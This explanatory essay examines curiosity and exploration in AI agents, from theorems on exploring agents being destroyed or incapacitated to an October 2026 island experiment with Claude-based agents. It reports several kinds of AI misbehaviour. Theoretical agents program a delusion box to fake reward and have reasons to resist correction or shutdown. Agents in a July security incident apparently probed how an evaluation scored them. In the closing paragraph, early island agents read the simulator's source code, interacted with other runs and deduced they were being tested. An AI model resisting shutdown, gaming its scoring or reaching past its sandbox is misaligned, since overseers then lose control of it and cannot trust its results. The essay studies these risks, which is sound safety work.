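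Developers can check whether their training code contained an exploration bonus. To tell whether a deployed agent has a lasting disposition to explore or seeks information only as a means to other goals, they would have to watch what it does when information stops being useful. Suppose a prize of 10 points lies behind one of two doors, and the agent can give up 1 point to look before it chooses. Guessing earns 5 points on average and looking first earns 9, so an agent that cares only about the prize will look. If someone it trusts then tells it where the prize is, looking no longer helps, so an agent that still gives up a point to look must have some other reason.

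That reason could be a habit left over from training. Testers could check by offering the agent unfamiliar kinds of novelty that require giving up different amounts of its prize. An agent with a lasting disposition should give up part of the prize for many kinds of new things, whereas a habit should appear only in situations that resemble training. The RND agents that kept playing with skulls and laser gates don't settle the matter, because they were still receiving their bonus.

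METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the main goal of the agents in a July security incident seemed to be understanding how an evaluation scored them. This does not establish an intrinsic drive, because any agent trying to get a high score benefits from knowing how the scoring works. The evidence would be stronger if the agents had kept investigating after the score stopped mattering to them.

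### The argument for concern

The argument for worrying about exploration is that capable agents need to explore, exploring means acting without knowing the consequences, and some consequences are permanent.

The first premise holds for an agent that has to learn everything from its own experience, like the one in the combination lock. The premise is weaker for an agent that starts with a large store of human knowledge, because it can often read what happened when somebody else tried. The agent still has to explore where no record exists, unless it settles for less than the best result.

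The second premise needs a qualification. A chemist who mixes two unfamiliar liquids in a fume hood doesn't know what will happen but has good reason to think the effects will stay inside the hood. An agent that reads a file or runs a simulation is in a similar position. Exploration is dangerous when the agent can't put a limit on the harm beforehand, and setting that limit is harder the less the agent knows about its surroundings.

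The third premise is the hardest to dispute, yet much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes it is false. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that researchers usually study environments in which the agent can reach any state from any other, so it can recover from every mistake. For example, an Atari agent that dies starts another game.

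Together, the premises imply only that exploring carries some risk. The risk depends on how much the agent explores, and Cohen and colleagues worked out what happens to an agent that explores enough to guarantee eventually acting optimally.

### Curiosity and the cat

Their theorem concerns an agent that lives a single life without restarts. Its environment can follow any rule that a computer could calculate, including rules that involve chance. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

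V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

where h is everything that has happened so far, V*(h) is the best return possible from that point, and V^π(h) is the return the agent's own policy π can expect. Like the PAC-MDP guarantee, this definition does not count falling into a trap against the agent.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent's expected return in the real environment never approaches the maximum, which would require nearly perfect rewards from then on. They call this the No Heaven Assumption. By the theorem, any event E is then certain either to happen or to become inaccessible. E is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for k steps would cause E with probability at least ε.

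If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent either dies or ends up with no recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. The researchers call the second outcome incapacitation because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof has two steps. Suppose the agent tries some course of action ten times and then never again, although the situation keeps coming up. The agent's experience can't rule out a world in which an eleventh attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. In that world, the agent would remain far below the optimum, which contradicts the guarantee. So the agent has to keep trying every course of action in every situation that keeps recurring.

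The second step is to limit the agent's chance of survival. If each attempt at a fatal plan succeeds with a probability of at least ε, the agent survives n attempts with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this limit is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time.

The danger comes from the guarantee of asymptotic optimality, not from seeking novelty. Cohen and colleagues note that the theorems cover a version of Thompson sampling, which pays no bonus for anything new, as well as two agents that explore for information gain. But no real system is known to have such a guarantee, and the theorems set no time limit within which the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated.

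"Incapacitated" is also a debatable word, since the definition would fit an agent that its designers had protected very well. E can be any event, including a disaster for the people nearby, and in that case everybody should want an agent that can no longer cause it.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that aren't asymptotically optimal. One example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximizes the reward it expects. AIXI may stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues show how this can happen using a simplified version of it with two actions. The first action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the second action never giving a reward and a 25% probability to it giving 1 from the start. Its discount factor is 0.9, and returns are scaled so that a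 constant reward of 0.5 has a return of 0.5.

Trying the second action at the first step is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets no reward, the chance that the action will ever give one drops to 1 in 103, and one more try is worth at most 0.455. The agent therefore returns to the safe action permanently, and won't find out if the second action starts giving rewards at step 200. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop trying.

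### Constraints, simulators and mentors

Research on safe exploration looks for ways to reduce the danger without giving up exploration. Some methods restrict the agent to actions that will probably let it return to its current state, or to actions that will probably lead to states similar to those it has already seen. Other methods change the agent's objective. For example, the agent can maximize its return under the worst transition probabilities its data allows, which is the opposite of optimism under uncertainty. All of these methods depend on the agent's existing beliefs about its environment, so they are least reliable in unfamiliar places.

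An agent can explore in a simulator, where its mistakes do no harm, and developers of self-driving cars already use this approach. But the agent learns only about dangers that the simulator includes, and it may learn to rely on the simulator's errors. For example, if simulated traffic repeats exactly, a robot may learn to depend on a gap that appeared by luck.

The agent can also leave exploration to somebody else. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which keeps two sets of beliefs, one about the environment and one about the policy of a mentor, such as a human pilot or surgeon. Most of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Sometimes it lets the mentor choose, more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching.

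Mentee provably eventually collects at least as much reward as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help provably falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. In a small test environment with permanent traps, Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents.

A simpler arrangement would let the agent explore while the mentor vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can recognize every danger, but they doubt that a mentor could do so in complex environments. A person may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and may not see the danger when an agent begins it.

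Mentee's guarantee assumes that the mentor's actual policy is among those the agent considers possible, and that the agent doesn't look ever further into the future as it ages. The theorem is about long-run reward, so it doesn't rule out a serious mistake while Mentee is acting on its own beliefs. Mentee is also an idealized agent that needs far more computation than any real agent could have.

### Agents that want only to know

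Some researchers have argued that curiosity could make an agent more trustworthy. Orseau's 2011 paper *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes an agent that receives no reward and only tries to explore its world as well as possible. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compares this kind of agent with three others in a world that contains a "delusion box". The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to display anything.

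An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show the maximum reward. It does so by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box existing, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. For r = 0.5, this threshold is 67%. An agent with a fixed goal programs the box to show that it has reached the goal. An agent whose goal is to predict its observations correctly programs the box to show something perfectly predictable.

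The knowledge-seeking agent has no such use for the box, because it already knows what it has programmed the box to show. Orseau told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

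The first version of the knowledge-seeking agent had the noisy-TV problem. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that it worked only in worlds without chance and that one could well call its attraction to noise a kind of self-delusion. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes this entropy-seeking agent from a later one that maximizes information gain. Orseau et al. showed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that the later agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

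Curiosity is one protection against self-deception, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent can also avoid it by calculating how good things are from its model of the world instead of from its sensor readings. If such an agent cared about people's health, for example, it would gain nothing by making its sensors show that everybody was well.

An agent with an accurate view of the world can still do harm. Ring and Orseau's agent seeks accurate information, and nothing in its goal concerns what it does to people to get it. For this agent, a trap is a situation where it can learn nothing more, so burning down a library it has already read might not count as one.

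Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can rewrite the agent's program. The knowledge-seeking agent must prevent such changes, because a less intelligent successor would learn less. It would therefore have a reason to resist people who wanted to correct it or switch it off. The other three agents have similar reasons, so curiosity does not remove this problem. The paper's case for the knowledge-seeking agent is informal in places, and its argument about the delusion box concerns an ideal agent that already knows how its environment works.

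### Would a curious AI keep humanity?

In a Fox News interview in April 2023, Elon Musk argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. When he presented his company xAI that July, he said the safest approach was to build a maximally curious AI, which would find a world with people more interesting than one without them.

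Curiosity would keep people safe only if the AI had a lasting disposition to be curious, strong enough to outweigh its other goals. Nobody has shown how to give an AI such a disposition reliably, and a bonus for novelty during training may not produce one. It also matters what the AI is curious about, because an agent that seeks surprise could prefer a television showing random noise to human history. Developers could instead use human standards of what is interesting by having a language model judge it, as OMNI does. But people's safety would then depend on those standards, and on how well the AI had copied them, rather than on curiosity.

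A drive for novelty would protect people only if the AI found studying them more interesting than anything else it could do with the same land, energy and materials. It might, because people are complicated and irreplaceable, so an AI that plans far ahead would lose a source of information by killing them. But the AI gains less information from any subject as it learns about it, and it might expect to learn more by covering farmland with telescopes.

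A future agent with a drive for novelty might not need many people to study. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate what share of humanity has some trait to within about one percentage point, and studying the other eight billion would improve that estimate only slightly.

Even if the AI wanted to study everybody, it might change them in the process. Scientists often learn more by interfering with something than by watching it, and many experiments destroy their subjects. For example, an AI could learn a lot about how a society copes with famine by causing one.

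Finally, an AI that finds people interesting might still treat them badly. Researchers breed laboratory mice in enormous numbers because the mice are useful to science, and kill most of them when the experiments end. People who do treat interesting animals well usually also care about the animals' welfare or have laws that require it. Curiosity gives an AI a reason to keep some people around, but the AI would need some other value to give them a decent life.

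### Thirteen agents on an island

These arguments concern imaginary agents, but *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, October 2026) reports what some existing ones do when nobody gives them a task. The researchers, at MIT, placed 13 copies of an agent called Eko, each on its own simulated island, for 30 hours. Eko was the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, with a body it controlled through text commands. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the program restored the island and cleared the model's context, but Eko kept the notes it had written in its memory files.

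The agents climbed, built towers, tested the island's physics and invented versions of basketball and bowling. One laid out a different figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Another decided that its record of 50 juggling catches didn't count because the catches had been too quick, and tried again under stricter rules. Cloos and colleagues argue that this behavior has four typical features of play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals pursued for their own sake, but they leave open whether the agents enjoyed it.

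The researchers then gave the 13 agents four tasks, with one hour for each, and compared them with 13 fresh copies that had empty memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the highest peak | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Failed to throw a block onto the peak from the ground | 3 of 13 | more than half |
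| Tallest tower | about the same | about the same |

The model's weights never changed, so any advantage had to come from the notes. To confirm this, the researchers deleted particular notes and ran the tasks again. The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other tasks did not change. Another agent had noted that throwing blocks was the only reliable way to stack them, which is false. Without that note, it built taller towers.

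Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump. The researchers hadn't known that their simulator allowed this. An AI coding tool had added the rule when it wrote the program. One agent needed 60 seconds to get a block onto the peak with this technique. After the researchers erased the technique from its notes, the agent needed 19 minutes.

The experiment shows that agents can pick up useful knowledge without an assigned task. No group spent 30 hours on ordinary tasks for comparison, so the results don't show whether agents learn more from play than from practice.

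It is harder to say whether the agents were curious. Digital Trends reported that they had no instructions on what to do next, but one of the agents' files described them as "naturally curious" and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without this file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the file but did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. The description was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for varied activity, so the choice of model seems to matter more.

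But the shorter prompt left other encouragement in place. Whenever any agent stopped, it automatically received the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The memory files also came with instructions to record techniques and note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which may have suggested experiments. Cloos and colleagues mention that, without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops. They treat this as a weakness in how current agents handle long sessions, but it means the variety they observed depended partly on the resets.

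A language model has also been trained on a lot of text about people in sandbox games, so it may produce what such a character would typically do next. This could still be a lasting disposition if it persisted when the agents had to give something up to explore, but these agents gave up nothing because they had no other goal. A better test would give them a task and put the ring and the rock slightly out of their way.

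Some early agents explored more than Cloos and colleagues had intended. Before the researchers confined each agent to a sandbox, they saw agents read the island's source code, or come across other runs of the experiment and interact with them. Some agents worked out from the folders' names and arrangement that they were the subjects of an experiment, and started taking notes on what it was testing.
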